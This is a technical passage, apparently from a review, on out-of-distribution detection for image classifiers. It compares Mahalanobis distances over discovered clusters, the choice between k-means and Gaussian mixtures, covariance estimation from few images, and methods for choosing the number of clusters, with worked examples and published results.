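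The points (6, 9) and (6, 7) are equally far from the first centre, one up and to the right, the other down and to the right. With the shared matrix, both score 1² + 1² = 2. The inverse of the first cluster's own matrix is

$$\Sigma_1^{-1}=\frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}$$

which gives a score of 3.6/0.36 = 10 for (6, 9) and 0.4/0.36, or about 1.1, for (6, 7). The second point lies along the ellipse and the first lies across it.

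| Point | Shared covariance | Own covariance |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 7) | 2 | 1.1 |
| (6, 9) | 2 | 10 |
| (6.8, 9.8) | 6.5 | 32.4 |
| Threshold accepting 95% of ID points | 7.1 | 6.0 |

With the shared matrix, the detector accepts all three points. The last one is 5.7 standard deviations from the centre of the ellipse, and the cluster would produce a point that far out only about once in eleven million draws. With a separate matrix for each cluster, the detector accepts only (6, 7).

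Dua and colleagues' score maps show the same pattern. The class-conditional detector with a shared covariance matrix detected out-of-distribution points far from the clusters but missed those near them, both on these data and on a second set with eight clusters. Müller and Hein found that class covariances also differ in many real networks, so the problem is not confined to artificial data.

### When k-means finds the wrong clusters

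Dua and colleagues chose a GMM over k-means, arguing that k-means learns only round clusters and so misses OOD points near a cluster. They support this with maps of scores on the two artificial datasets but give no detection rates.

On the two-cluster data, however, k-means should find the right clusters. It divides the points at the vertical line halfway between the centres, which is 4.5 standard deviations from each mean along the first feature, so only about one point in 300,000 falls on the wrong side. If the detector fits a covariance matrix to each k-means cluster, it recovers both ellipses, and (6, 9) again scores 10. On these data, the benefit disappears only if the detector assumes round clusters, as k-means does, and measures Euclidean distance to the centres.

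K-means can also lose the benefit when long clusters lie close together, because it minimises the average squared distance from each point to the centre of its cluster. Suppose the training data form two horizontal stripes, centred at (0, 0) and (0, 4), each with a standard deviation of 10 along the first feature and 0.5 along the second. The average is 100.25 if each stripe is a cluster, but only about 40.6 if the clusters are the left and right halves of the data, so minimising it cuts both stripes down the middle instead of separating them.

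The right-hand cluster then contains half of each stripe, and its mean is at about (8, 2), in the empty gap between the stripes. An input at that point gets a score of almost 0, the best possible, even if the cluster is given its own covariance matrix after the clustering. A GMM that has found the two stripes gives the same input a score of 16.6.

*Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tests a different detector and reports that the choice of clustering method hardly mattered. The detector uses Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, in which every connection is an adjustable curve that depends on one number. Training changes a curve only near the values that occur in the training data. The detector runs an input through a trained network and an untrained copy, and treats the input as OOD if the two respond almost identically.

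Because each curve depends on a single feature, this detector can miss an input whose features are each ordinary but unusual in combination. Canevaro and colleagues therefore divide the training data, either by class labels or with k-means, train one network on each part and keep the most favourable score. They report that the choice of clustering algorithm does not significantly affect detection, and prefer k-means because it is simple and works well on large datasets.

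Their result does not contradict Dua and colleagues, because the two detectors use the clusters differently. The Kolmogorov-Arnold detector never computes a covariance matrix, so elliptical clusters help it less. It only needs the data split into parts where looking at one feature at a time is good enough. But the result weakens any general claim that detectors need a GMM. The artificial maps do not show how often k-means, used with the Mahalanobis distance on real features, splits clusters that a GMM would keep whole.

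### What the smallest distance leaves out

With a separate covariance matrix for each cluster, the Mahalanobis distance no longer ranks inputs by how densely the training data surround them. The logarithm of a cluster's contribution to the GMM density is

$$\log\left(\pi_c\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c)\right)=-\tfrac12\left(d_c+\log\det\Sigma_c-2\log\pi_c\right)-\tfrac{m}{2}\log 2\pi$$

where d_c is the squared distance to cluster c. The determinant of Σ_c measures the volume over which the cluster spreads. If all clusters share one covariance matrix, the determinant is the same for each and has no effect on the ranking. With own covariances it differs between clusters, and TAP-Mahalanobis leaves it out, along with the cluster's share π_c.

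The narrow cluster (mean 0, variance 1) and the wide cluster (mean 20, variance 100) from before show the difference. The point 1.5 is 1.5 standard deviations from the narrow cluster's mean, and the point 35 is 1.5 standard deviations from the wide cluster's mean, so both score 1.5² = 2.25. But the training data is about ten times denser at 1.5, because the wide cluster spreads the same number of points over ten times the distance.

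Leaving out the determinant is reasonable if the aim is to treat all clusters alike. In both clusters, about 13% of the members lie more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, so a single threshold produces the same rate of false alarms in each. A score based on the density would flag members of the wide cluster more often. In many dimensions, that score would depend mostly on which cluster an input belongs to. For example, if two clusters have 512 features and the standard deviations of one are 10% larger, their log-determinants differ by about 98, which is three times the spread of the distance within a cluster.

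The omission does more harm when one cluster is a mix of unrelated images. Suppose the narrow cluster holds 99% of the training data, and the other 1% are scattered, unusual images that the GMM has grouped into the wide cluster. An input at 20 then gets a score of 0, even though the training data are as sparse there as they are 3.8 standard deviations from the centre of the narrow cluster, where that cluster gives a score above 14. A few unusual training images can therefore produce low scores across a large, almost empty region, and the detector accepts every OOD input that falls there. Adding the determinant and the share to the score would correct this but cause more false alarms on the unusual images.

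### How many images a covariance matrix needs

Own covariances also require much more data. The squared distances of a cluster's training points to their own mean always average m, the number of features. New points from the same Gaussian score higher, because the matrix fits the training points more closely than it fits the cluster they came from. For a cluster of n training points, the expected score of a new one is

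$$E[d]=\frac{m(n+1)}{n-m-2}$$

| Training images in the cluster | Features | Average score, training images | Average score, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 512 | 512 | 517 |
| 5,000 | 512 | 512 | 571 |
| 1,000 | 512 | 512 | 1,055 |
| 1,200 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 7,068 |

Setting the threshold on held-out images corrects for the higher average score, but the scores also become noisier. By chance, the estimated variance is too small in some directions, and the inverse matrix gives those directions too much weight. In the earlier example, OOD inputs had 20% more variance in every direction. With 512 features and a 5% false-alarm rate, a detector catches about 90% of them using the exact covariance matrix, but about 65% using one estimated from 1,000 images.

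If the network has 1,024 features and the GMM has one cluster per class, the last row of the table roughly matches ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes with about 1,200 training images each. The 1,000 covariance matrices then have 525 million distinct entries. The shortage of images per cluster could explain why GMMs had not worked as post-hoc detectors for ImageNet by 2025, although Müller and Hein give no reason. They remark that GMMs have worked on smaller datasets, but only with changes to the network's training, such as spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly a layer can stretch its input.

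Using fewer clusters would ease the shortage. Ten clusters would have about 120,000 images each, but each would also contain about 100 classes, and a single Gaussian is less likely to fit such a mixture.

### Features trained without labels

TAP-Mahalanobis needs no labels itself, but labels may still have shaped the features if the network learned to classify. Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), in *SSD*, removed labels from the training of the network as well. SSD trains a network by contrastive learning. It makes two altered versions of every training image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and teaches the network to recognise which versions belong together. If u_i and u_j are the normalised output vectors for two versions of one image, the loss is

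$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(u_i^Tu_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(u_i^Tu_k/\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over all other vectors in the batch and τ is a constant. The loss is small when u_i points in the same direction as u_j and away from the vectors of other images.

SSD then normalises the features, clusters them with k-means, and scores an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster, using a separate covariance matrix for each cluster. But its main results use a single cluster, because Sehwag and colleagues found that additional clusters lowered the AUROC on the final features. These results therefore show how well contrastive features work with one Gaussian, and provide no evidence that discovered clusters help.

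The table compares SSD with the Mahalanobis distance computed on a network of the same design trained with labels. STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10 but has larger images and only 5,000 labelled training images.

| ID data (2021) | OOD data | AUROC, SSD | AUROC, trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 94.9% | 94.5% |
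| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.6% | 55.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 82.9% | 98.8% |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | 94.8% | 84.0% |

Over 18 pairs with these three ID datasets, SSD had a higher AUROC than the network with labels on 13, tied on two and did worse on three. The comparison favours the network with labels, because Sehwag and colleagues scored it both with the true classes and with clusters and reported the better result. Older methods without labels did far worse. An autoencoder, which flags images that it reconstructs badly, had an AUROC of 2.5% for street numbers after training on CIFAR-10, which means that nearly all of them scored as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images.

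Labels can also be too coarse to help. When Sehwag and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two or five groups, detectors that rely on labels became much worse at flagging CIFAR-100 images as out-of-distribution. SSD was unaffected because it ignores the labels. Label-based detectors might have the same weakness with a bone-age model whose only classes are "under ten" and "ten or over".

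Contrastive training teaches the network to give all altered versions of an image similar features, so the detector may miss the kinds of changes used to make those versions. Dua and colleagues tested this by training SSD on CIFAR-10 with random changes in brightness. When the brightness factors ranged from 0.6 to 1.4, SSD failed to detect test images with brightness changes in that range. When they ranged from 0 to 2, it missed even extremely dark and extremely bright images. A hospital that wants a warning about over-bright X-rays would have to leave brightness changes out of the training.

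SSD is also not post-hoc in the sense that TAP-Mahalanobis is. A hospital could train an SSD network alongside the bone-age model it has bought, but the distances would be measured in the new network's features. An X-ray with ordinary features in that network could still have unusual features in the bone-age model.

Sehwag and colleagues also tried a version for the case where a few OOD images are available. It fits a second Gaussian to them and subtracts the distance to that Gaussian from the distance to the ID data. Five images from each OOD class are far too few for a covariance matrix with about two thousand features, so they used a shrinkage estimator, which blends the estimated matrix Σ with a round one:

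$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}}=(1-\rho)\,\Sigma+\rho\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{m}\,I$$

Here I is the identity matrix and ρ is a weight between 0 and 1. For any ρ above 0, the result has an inverse, however few images there are. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, this version raised the AUROC from 69.6% to 78.3%. Without altered copies of the OOD images, the AUROC was 77.1%. The same estimator could help when a cluster has too few training images.

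### A near-perfect result from 2025

Salhab, Ameyed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence*, use similar contrastive features but keep many clusters. They reduce the number of features with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of largest variance. They then link every training image to its seven nearest neighbours and apply the Louvain method to find groups with more links inside them than chance would produce. The score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest group, using that group's covariance matrix.

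A detector trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10 had a reported AUROC of 99.9%, compared with 69.6% for SSD on the same near-OOD task. The reported AUROC was also 99.9% with the two datasets swapped, and at least 99.7% on street numbers with either training set.

The clusters do not seem to explain this jump. When Salhab and colleagues replaced the Louvain method with k-means, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 stayed at 99.9%. It barely changed when they linked each image to 5 or 11 neighbours instead of 7. They chose 7 because it gave close to the true number of classes, with 109 clusters for CIFAR-100 and 13 for CIFAR-10. That choice uses knowledge of the labels, but it cannot have inflated the result much if the other values work about as well.

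More seriously, the ID test images may also have been used to form the clusters, since the paper does not state that they were held out. With 109 groups, each covariance matrix is estimated from about 460 images. If the detector kept 128 features, for example, the average score would be 128 for training images and about 179 for new images from the same Gaussian. Comparing training images with new ones would then give an AUROC of about 96% even if both came from the same distribution. The 99.9% result therefore needs to be confirmed on held-out ID images before it counts as evidence for discovered clusters.

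### Training the network on discovered clusters

Clusters can also replace labels during training. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels*, Cohen, Abutbul and Hoshen (2021) cluster the training images, then fine-tune a pretrained network to predict each image's cluster as if it were a class. They use SCAN, a clustering method based on a neural network. SCAN learns contrastive features, trains a classifier to put each image in the same cluster as its nearest neighbours while keeping the clusters about equal in size, and then retrains the classifier on its own assignments.

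Here the clustering method made a clear difference. The table gives the results for a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data.

| Groups used for fine-tuning (2021) | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 86.5% |
| K-means | 87.3% |
| SCAN | 93.3% |

If the clustering groups images poorly, the network learns features that reflect the wrong distinctions. SCAN's groups matched the true classes for 88.3% of the CIFAR-10 images. With a vision transformer, Cohen and colleagues reached an AUROC of 96.7%, compared with 98.4% for a similar method trained on the true labels, so the imperfect groups lowered the AUROC by less than two points. But the pretrained ResNet had already learned from ImageNet's labels, so only the ID data were unlabelled.

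Fine-tuning can also make a pretrained network lose useful features. When Cohen and colleagues ran SCAN directly on the pretrained network, the AUROC was 89.3%, four points below their two-stage method. The two-stage method's AUROC still varied between 88.9% and 92.9% over the five rounds of training, and picking the best round requires OOD images. So they averaged the network's weights over the rounds, which gave the 93.3%.

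The final score uses the distance to the nearest training image instead of the Mahalanobis distance. A few wrong assignments are enough to distort a cluster's covariance matrix. Suppose a cluster has mean 0 and variance 1, but 5% of the points assigned to it belong to another cluster near 20. Its mean moves to 1 and its variance rises to 20. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an input at 6 then falls from 36 to 1.25, so the detector accepts it. The distance to the nearest training image hardly changes, since there is still no training image near 6. In the paper's own comparison, though, the best score depended on the dataset, so this risk does not always rule out the Mahalanobis distance.

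SCAN is also limited by its tendency to form groups of equal size, and Cohen and colleagues expect worse results on unbalanced data. A hospital's hand X-rays may well be unbalanced, with many images of school-age children and few of infants. SCAN might then split the common ages into several groups and merge the rare ages with neighbouring ones.

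## Why the number of clusters is hard to choose

TAP-Mahalanobis measures an input's distance to the nearest discovered cluster, which requires choosing the number of clusters K before fitting. If K is too small, one Gaussian has to cover several separate groups, and inputs in the empty space between them look in-distribution. If K is too large, each covariance matrix is estimated from so few images that the distances become unreliable. Between these extremes, the best K depends on the network and on OOD inputs that aren't available when K is chosen.

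### One Gaussian over two groups

Dua and colleagues' two artificial clusters, centred at (5, 8) and (14, 8) with correlations of −0.8 and +0.8, show the effect of too small a K.

With K = 1, the mean lies halfway between the centres, at (9.5, 8), where there are no training data. The two correlations cancel, and the distance of each centre from the mean adds 4.5² = 20.25 to the first feature's variance of 1:

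$$\Sigma_0=\begin{pmatrix}21.25&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

An input at (9.5, 8) therefore gets a score of 0, the best possible. Even the centres of the two clusters score worse, at 20.25/21.25, or about 0.95.

With K = 2 and own covariances, the same input deviates from the first centre by 4.5 along the first feature and by nothing along the second. Its squared distance is

$$d=\frac{4.5^2}{0.36}=56.25$$

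and the distance to the second centre is the same. The input is thus 7.5 standard deviations from both clusters.

| Input | Score, K = 1 | Score, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (9.5, 8), between the clusters | 0 | 56.3 |
| (5, 8), centre of the first cluster | 0.95 | 0 |
| (6, 9), across the first ellipse | 1.6 | 10 |
| Threshold accepting 95% of ID inputs | 5.0 | 6.0 |

The detector with one cluster accepts all three inputs, and the one with two clusters accepts only the real cluster centre. More data would not help the single Gaussian, because its mean and covariance are already exact and the error comes from its shape.

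### Splitting a group that is already Gaussian

An extra cluster does much less harm, at least with unlimited data. Suppose the training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the clustering splits them at 0. The halves have means of about −0.80 and 0.80 and a variance of about 0.36 each. An input at 1.96 scores 3.84 with one cluster and 3.72 with two, and in both cases 5% of ID inputs score higher. If the thresholds are set to reject that 5%, both detectors accept exactly the inputs between −1.96 and 1.96.

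With more features, the halves would be two overlapping ellipses, and the accepted region would change shape a little. This error is small compared with accepting the empty space between two groups. A large K would be sensible if covariance matrices could be estimated well from any number of images, but every split leaves fewer images for each matrix.

### Estimating a covariance matrix from few images

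A cluster of n images gives n deviations from the cluster mean. These deviations add up to zero, so at most n − 1 of them are linearly independent. If n is no larger than the number of features m, the estimated variance is therefore zero in at least one direction. The covariance matrix is then singular, so it has no inverse and the Mahalanobis distance is undefined.

Adding a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix makes it invertible, but the true variance remains unknown in directions where the estimated variance is zero. If the constant is 0.00001, an image that deviates by 0.1 in one of these directions gets 0.1²/0.00001 = 1,000 added to its score. An ordinary new image can easily deviate that much in a direction where a few training images happened to agree.

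If a cluster has somewhat more than m images, its covariance matrix can be inverted, but the inverse is a poor estimate. Suppose a feature has a true variance of 1 and the estimate is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. The estimate is right on average, but the distance divides by it, and the average of 1/0.5 and 1/1.5 is 1.33 instead of 1. Underestimating the variance increases the distance more than overestimating it decreases the distance.

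For Gaussian features, the formula in the previous section for the average score of a new image follows in three steps:

1. The cluster mean comes from n images, so it has an error of its own. The deviation of a new ID input from the estimated mean has covariance (1 + 1/n)Σ, where Σ is the true covariance matrix.
2. The estimated covariance matrix, multiplied by n, follows the Wishart distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution is the matrix version of the chi-square distribution. The average of the inverse is known:

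$$E\left[\hat\Sigma^{-1}\right]=\frac{n}{n-m-2}\,\Sigma^{-1}$$

3. For Gaussian data, the estimated mean and the estimated covariance matrix are independent, so the two effects multiply. Each of the m directions contributes the same amount:

$$E[d]=\left(1+\frac1n\right)\frac{n}{n-m-2}\,m=\frac{m(n+1)}{n-m-2}$$

The formula requires n to be larger than m + 2.

Dua and colleagues' bone-age experiments have 9,811 training X-rays and 128 features, and K goes up to 32. If all clusters were the same size, new ID images would score as follows:

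| K | Images per cluster | Average score of a new ID image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,811 | 130 |
| 8 | 1,226 | 143 |
| 16 | 613 | 163 |
| 32 | 307 | 223 |
| 64 | 153 | 857 |
| 77 | 127 | no inverse |

The inflation is modest up to about K = 10, then grows quickly. Real clusters also differ in size, so as K grows, some have too few images well before the average cluster does. These features pass through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a feature is zero for every image in a cluster, its variance in that cluster is zero, however many images the cluster has.

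### When clusters differ in size

If every cluster had the same inflation, a threshold set on held-out images would compensate for most of it. Unequal inflation is worse because the detector applies a single threshold to distances from all clusters.

Suppose one cluster has 5,000 training images and another, far away from it, has 300, and each image has 128 features. New ID images score 131 on average in the large cluster and 227 in the small one. If both clusters were large, a threshold of about 160 would give 5% false alarms. But the small cluster makes up 5.7% of the data, and nearly all its images score above 160, so the threshold has to rise to about 187 to keep false alarms at 5%.

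At this threshold, the detector wrongly flags about 86% of the small cluster's new images and almost none of the large cluster's. The badly estimated small cluster also makes the detector less sensitive to OOD inputs everywhere, including near the large cluster. For example, if OOD inputs spread around the large cluster's centre with 30% more variance than its own images, the detector would catch about 68% of them at a threshold of 160 but only about 22% at 187.

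The inflation also affects which cluster the detector measures as nearest. If an ID image lies between a large cluster and a small one, its measured distance to the small one is too large, so the detector is more likely to match it to the large one.

Multiplying each cluster's distance by (n − m − 2)/(n + 1) would make the averages equal again, but the small cluster's scores would still be more scattered, with a standard deviation of about 17% of their average, compared with 13% in the large cluster. Sinhamahapatra, Koner and colleagues (2022), in *Is it all a cluster game?*, tried another remedy, a separate threshold for each cluster, because the clusters in their networks differed in width. In one network, the radius that contained 95% of a cluster's training images was almost 2.5 times as large for the widest cluster as for the narrowest. Yet a single threshold usually gave a slightly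 higher AUROC than separate ones. They suggest that one threshold was good enough because the clusters overlapped so much.

### Criteria that use only the training data

Statisticians have several standard ways of choosing K. The simplest is the likelihood, the probability density that the fitted model assigns to the training data. It cannot choose K by itself, because a mixture with one more Gaussian can always fit the training data at least as well. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) therefore adds a penalty for complexity:

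$$\mathrm{BIC}=p\ln N-2\ln L$$

Here L is the likelihood, N is the number of training inputs and p is the number of estimated parameters. The best K has the lowest BIC.

With 128 features, each additional cluster requires 8,256 covariance entries, 128 mean values and one share, or 8,385 values. For 9,811 X-rays, adding a cluster improves BIC only if the average log-density rises by more than 3.9 per image, which makes a typical X-ray about fifty times as likely under the model. This penalty rules out most values of K at which the covariance matrices break down. But the K with the best BIC can still be bad for detection, as two artificial datasets show.

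In the first example, the two-cluster data with 6,000 points, going from one cluster to two raises the log-likelihood by about 8,000, while the penalty is only 26, so BIC clearly prefers K = 2. This is also the right choice for detection, because the detector can then flag points that lie in the gap between the clusters.

The second dataset consists of 10,000 inputs from the earlier example, in which 1% of the training images lie scattered around 20 and the rest form a narrow cluster around 0. Two clusters again raise the log-likelihood by about 8,000, which is more than the penalty, now 14, so BIC prefers K = 2. But with K = 2, the detector accepts an input at 20, which it would reject with K = 1 because the input's score of 66 is above the threshold of 0.7.

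Two Gaussians describe each dataset better than one, as BIC indicates, but whether they improve detection depends on where the OOD inputs lie. In the second dataset, an OOD input at −5 would be flagged with K = 1 or K = 2, so K matters only if OOD inputs fall among the scattered images. Likelihood on held-out ID data has the same limitation as BIC because it also involves no OOD inputs.

The silhouette score measures how well the clusters are separated. For each point, it takes the average distance a to the other points of its own cluster and the average distance b to the points of the nearest other cluster:

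$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The silhouette score is close to 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and negative for points closer to another cluster than to their own. It is defined only for two or more clusters, so choosing K by this score rules out K = 1, even where a single Gaussian gives the best out-of-distribution detection.

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues used a generalisation of this score on networks trained in different ways. Supervised contrastive learning, which pulls all images of a class together, produced well-separated clusters. SimCLR, the contrastive method that Sehwag and colleagues used for SSD, ignores the labels and produced overlapping clusters. SimCLR features still detected OOD images about as well as the others did. Good detection therefore did not require good separation, and choosing the K with the best separation could miss the best detector.

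Choosing K by its performance on a sample of OOD images would avoid this problem only for OOD images like those in the sample. A K chosen on images of street numbers can fail on photographs of scenes, as the layer weights of the original Mahalanobis detector did.

### Experiments that vary K

Sehwag and colleagues clustered the features from each of a ResNet's four blocks, varying the number of clusters, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. As the number of clusters increased, AUROC rose in the first three blocks but fell in the last, which detected OOD images best. On networks trained with labels, however, more clusters helped.

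Part of the difference between blocks may come from covariance estimation. The last block of a ResNet typically has eight times as many features as the first, so its covariance matrices need far more images. For example, the last block of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. If CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were split into 25 equal clusters, each would have 2,000 images, too few for its covariance matrix to be invertible. AUROC could therefore fall even if the additional clusters were real groups.

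The training method is another plausible reason. A network trained to classify pulls each class into a separate clump, so several Gaussians fit better than one. SimCLR pushes individual images apart, and its loss doesn't reward forming separate clumps.

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues examined this more widely. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in three ways, with ordinary classification training, supervised contrastive learning and SimCLR. They then replaced the labelled classes with one cluster or with 5, 10, 15 or more, found by k-means or a GMM, and scored inputs by Mahalanobis distance with own covariances or by cosine similarity. Their results depend strongly on the combination:

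- With SimCLR and the Mahalanobis distance, K = 1 was best in almost all cases, and AUROC fell as K grew. The single Gaussian rivalled detectors based on the true classes.
- With supervised training on CIFAR-10, ten clusters did about as well as the ten true classes, and further clusters changed little. About 90% of the images in a typical k-means cluster came from one class after supervised contrastive training, so the clusters were nearly the classes anyway.
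- With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, clusters generally made the Mahalanobis distance worse. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues suggest that they used too few clusters for 100 classes.
- Cosine similarity behaved differently. It did poorly with K = 1 and improved up to about ten clusters on CIFAR-10, and it was still improving at the largest K on CIFAR-100.

The right number of clusters depends on the distance used. Cosine similarity needs several clusters because it describes each one only by the direction of its mean. Mahalanobis distance also uses a covariance matrix, which can describe a single broad cluster quite well.

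They also scored inputs by the full density of the GMM instead of the smallest distance. This score was about as good as the others and remained steady as K changed, probably because the density includes each cluster's share and volume, which the smallest distance ignores. When a GMM splits a cluster, the densities of the parts still add up to roughly the density of the whole, but the distance to the nearest part can change. If this result holds on other networks, it would be a reason to prefer the density when K is uncertain, despite the false alarms it causes on wide clusters.

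The experiment also compared GMM and k-means clusters on real features. With the Mahalanobis distance, the GMM clusters were only slightly better. This supports Dua and colleagues' choice of a GMM, but the advantage is much smaller than their artificial data suggest.

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues conclude there is no clear winner and "not even a solid trend, yet". With a smaller ResNet-18, AUROC was much lower overall, and SimCLR moved ahead of the supervised methods. So the best combination can change even when the training and test images stay the same.

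Dua and colleagues varied the number of clusters, K, in TAP-Mahalanobis on bone-age X-rays and ImageNet, and the best K changed with the task and the dataset. On their artificial data, the method missed some OOD points at certain values of K but detected them at others. They therefore combine the scores from many values of K instead of choosing one.

K had a much smaller effect in one of their tests, which treated one class of CIFAR-10 as normal and the other nine as anomalies. The features came from an autoencoder trained only on images of the normal class. The table gives the average AUROC over all ten choices of the normal class, and separate results for four of them.

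| Normal class (2022) | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 62.7% | 62.8% | 62.9% | 60.3% |
| Aeroplane | 69.2% | 73.0% | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Cat | 52.3% | 50.7% | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| Frog | 77.8% | 74.7% | 76.1% | 75.3% |
| Ship | 64.0% | 66.2% | 61.3% | 54.8% |

The averages for one, two and three clusters are practically equal, but the results for individual classes vary more. For ships, AUROC falls by more than 11 points between K = 2 and K = 4, while for cats, K = 4 is best. Each of the four values of K is best for at least one of the ten classes. The paper doesn't report the spread over repeated runs for this test, so some of these differences could be due to chance, for example in how the GMM was initialized.

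Even so, the table gives an upper limit on how much a better choice of K could help. If someone knew the best K for every class, the average AUROC would be 64.0%, only 1.3 points above that of a single Gaussian. Always choosing the worst K would give 59.6%, about 3 points below the single Gaussian.

The features matter far more than the number of clusters, because clustering cannot recover information that the features lack. On the same test, SSD averaged 90.0% with a single Gaussian on features from contrastive training, 27 points more than with the best K on the autoencoder's features.

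The decline at K = 4 may again be due to small clusters. Each class of CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images. If the autoencoder produced 512 features, as an ordinary ResNet-18 does, the average score of a new normal image would rise from 571 with one cluster to 870 with four of equal size.

All these experiments are from 2021 and 2022, and most use small images. Müller and Hein found in 2025 that dividing each feature vector by its length makes class variances more similar. SSD already does this, but TAP-Mahalanobis does not, and its best K might change if it did.

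### More classes can make detection harder

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove a result about the number of Gaussians. Their score adds up a contribution from every class instead of keeping only the smallest distance:

$$S(z)=\sum_{j=1}^{C}e^{-d_j/2}$$

A high value of S means the input looks in-distribution. If the classes are equally common Gaussians with a shared covariance, S, unlike the smallest distance, is proportional to the density of the ID features. In practice, the two scores are almost the same. The value of −2 log S is never larger than the smallest distance and never more than 2 log C below it. With 100 classes, this gap is at most 9.2, which is small compared with the distance's spread of 32 with 512 features. On a network trained on CIFAR-100, both scores had an average FPR95 of 57.0% over six OOD collections.

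The theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The ID features follow C Gaussians, one for each class.
2. All classes are equally common.
3. Every covariance matrix is the identity.
4. The class means all lie at distance r from the origin, in directions at right angles to one another, so any two of them are √2·r apart.
5. The OOD inputs follow a Gaussian centred at the origin, also with the identity as its covariance matrix.

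Write A(γ) for the average contribution of a class to the score of an input whose own Gaussian is centred at distance γ from that class. Working out the integral gives

$$A(\gamma)=2^{-m/2}\,e^{-\gamma^2/4}$$

An ID input gets A(0) from its own class and A(√2·r) from each of the other C − 1. An OOD input gets A(r) from all C classes. The difference between the average scores is

$$\Delta=A(0)-A(r)-(C-1)\left[A(r)-A(\sqrt2\,r)\right]$$

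The OOD inputs are closer to each class than the other classes' ID inputs are, so the term in brackets is positive and every additional class reduces Δ. With r = 2, and in units of A(0), Δ is 0.63 for one class, 0.40 for two, 0.17 for three and −0.07 for four. With four classes, the OOD inputs have a higher average score than the ID inputs.

Morteza and Li also ran simulations with r = 10 and 512 features, and FPR95 rose as the number of classes increased from 10 to 100. The formula for Δ accounts for almost none of this rise. At r = 10, adding a class reduces Δ by only about one part in seventy billion, because classes that far away contribute almost nothing to the average score.

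The nearest distance explains the rise better. In this simulation, the squared distance from an OOD input to any particular class averages 512 + 100 = 612. Some classes are closer by chance, and the more classes there are, the closer the nearest one tends to be. The squared distance to the nearest class averages about 581 with ten classes and about 562 with 100. For ID inputs it still averages 512, because their own class remains the nearest, and the threshold stays at about 566. A typical OOD input is therefore above the threshold with ten classes and slightly below it with 100.

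This mechanism also applies to discovered clusters, since an OOD input is more likely to be close to some centre when there are more centres. But C in the theorem is the number of classes in the data, so increasing it adds new kinds of training image. Increasing K divides the same images more finely, which also brings ID inputs closer to their nearest centre. The theorem therefore explains why detection tends to be harder on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but it does not imply that a small K is better on a given dataset.

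### Leaving room for a new cluster

A Dirichlet-process mixture is a Bayesian model that does not fix the number of clusters in advance. It always assigns some probability to the next input starting a new cluster. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) uses that probability as an OOD score.

For a new input with features z, the model compares the existing clusters with a possible new one:

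$$P(\text{cluster }k\mid z)\propto N_k\,p(z\mid\mathcal D_k),\qquad P(\text{new cluster}\mid z)\propto\alpha\,p(z)$$

Here N_k is the number of training inputs in cluster k, and p(z | 𝒟_k) is the model's predicted density for that cluster given its data 𝒟_k. The density p(z) is the prediction for a cluster that has no data yet, averaged over the possible positions of its centre. The constant α controls how much probability the model gives to new clusters.

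Suppose there is one feature and two classes with means 5 and −5, each with variance 1 and 500 training inputs. Suppose also that class centres follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 25. An input from an unknown class then has variance 26.

| Input | Relative distance | New cluster, α = 1 | New cluster, α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, at a class mean | −1.0 | 0.02% | 2.4% |
| 8, three standard deviations out | 6.5 | 1.0% | 51% |
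| 0, between the classes | 25 | 98% | 99.98% |

Changing α changes the probabilities but not the order of the inputs, so α acts only as a threshold. The relative Mahalanobis distance puts the inputs in the same order. Linderman and colleagues explain this agreement by proving that half the relative distance is close to the log-odds of a new cluster, up to a constant, if the classes share a covariance matrix, have many training inputs each and lie far apart compared with their width. The remaining difference is at most about the logarithm of the number of classes, and arises because the mixture adds up the evidence for all classes, while the relative distance uses only the class with the strongest evidence.

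The result supports the Bayesian reading of the single Gaussian in the relative distance, as a description of where an unknown class might lie.

However, Linderman and colleagues take the groups from the class labels, and the process allows for only one more. The method therefore does not estimate how many clusters the training features contain, so it cannot choose K for a model that predicts bone age in years.

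Dirichlet-process mixtures can find groups without labels, and Linderman and colleagues cite earlier methods that use them this way. One from 2011 divides a dataset into clusters and treats very small clusters as outliers. Another from 2024 combines many mixtures, each fitted to a random projection of part of the data.

Without labels, α does affect the number of clusters. Before seeing any features, the model expects N inputs to form this many clusters on average:

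$$E[K]=\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+i}$$

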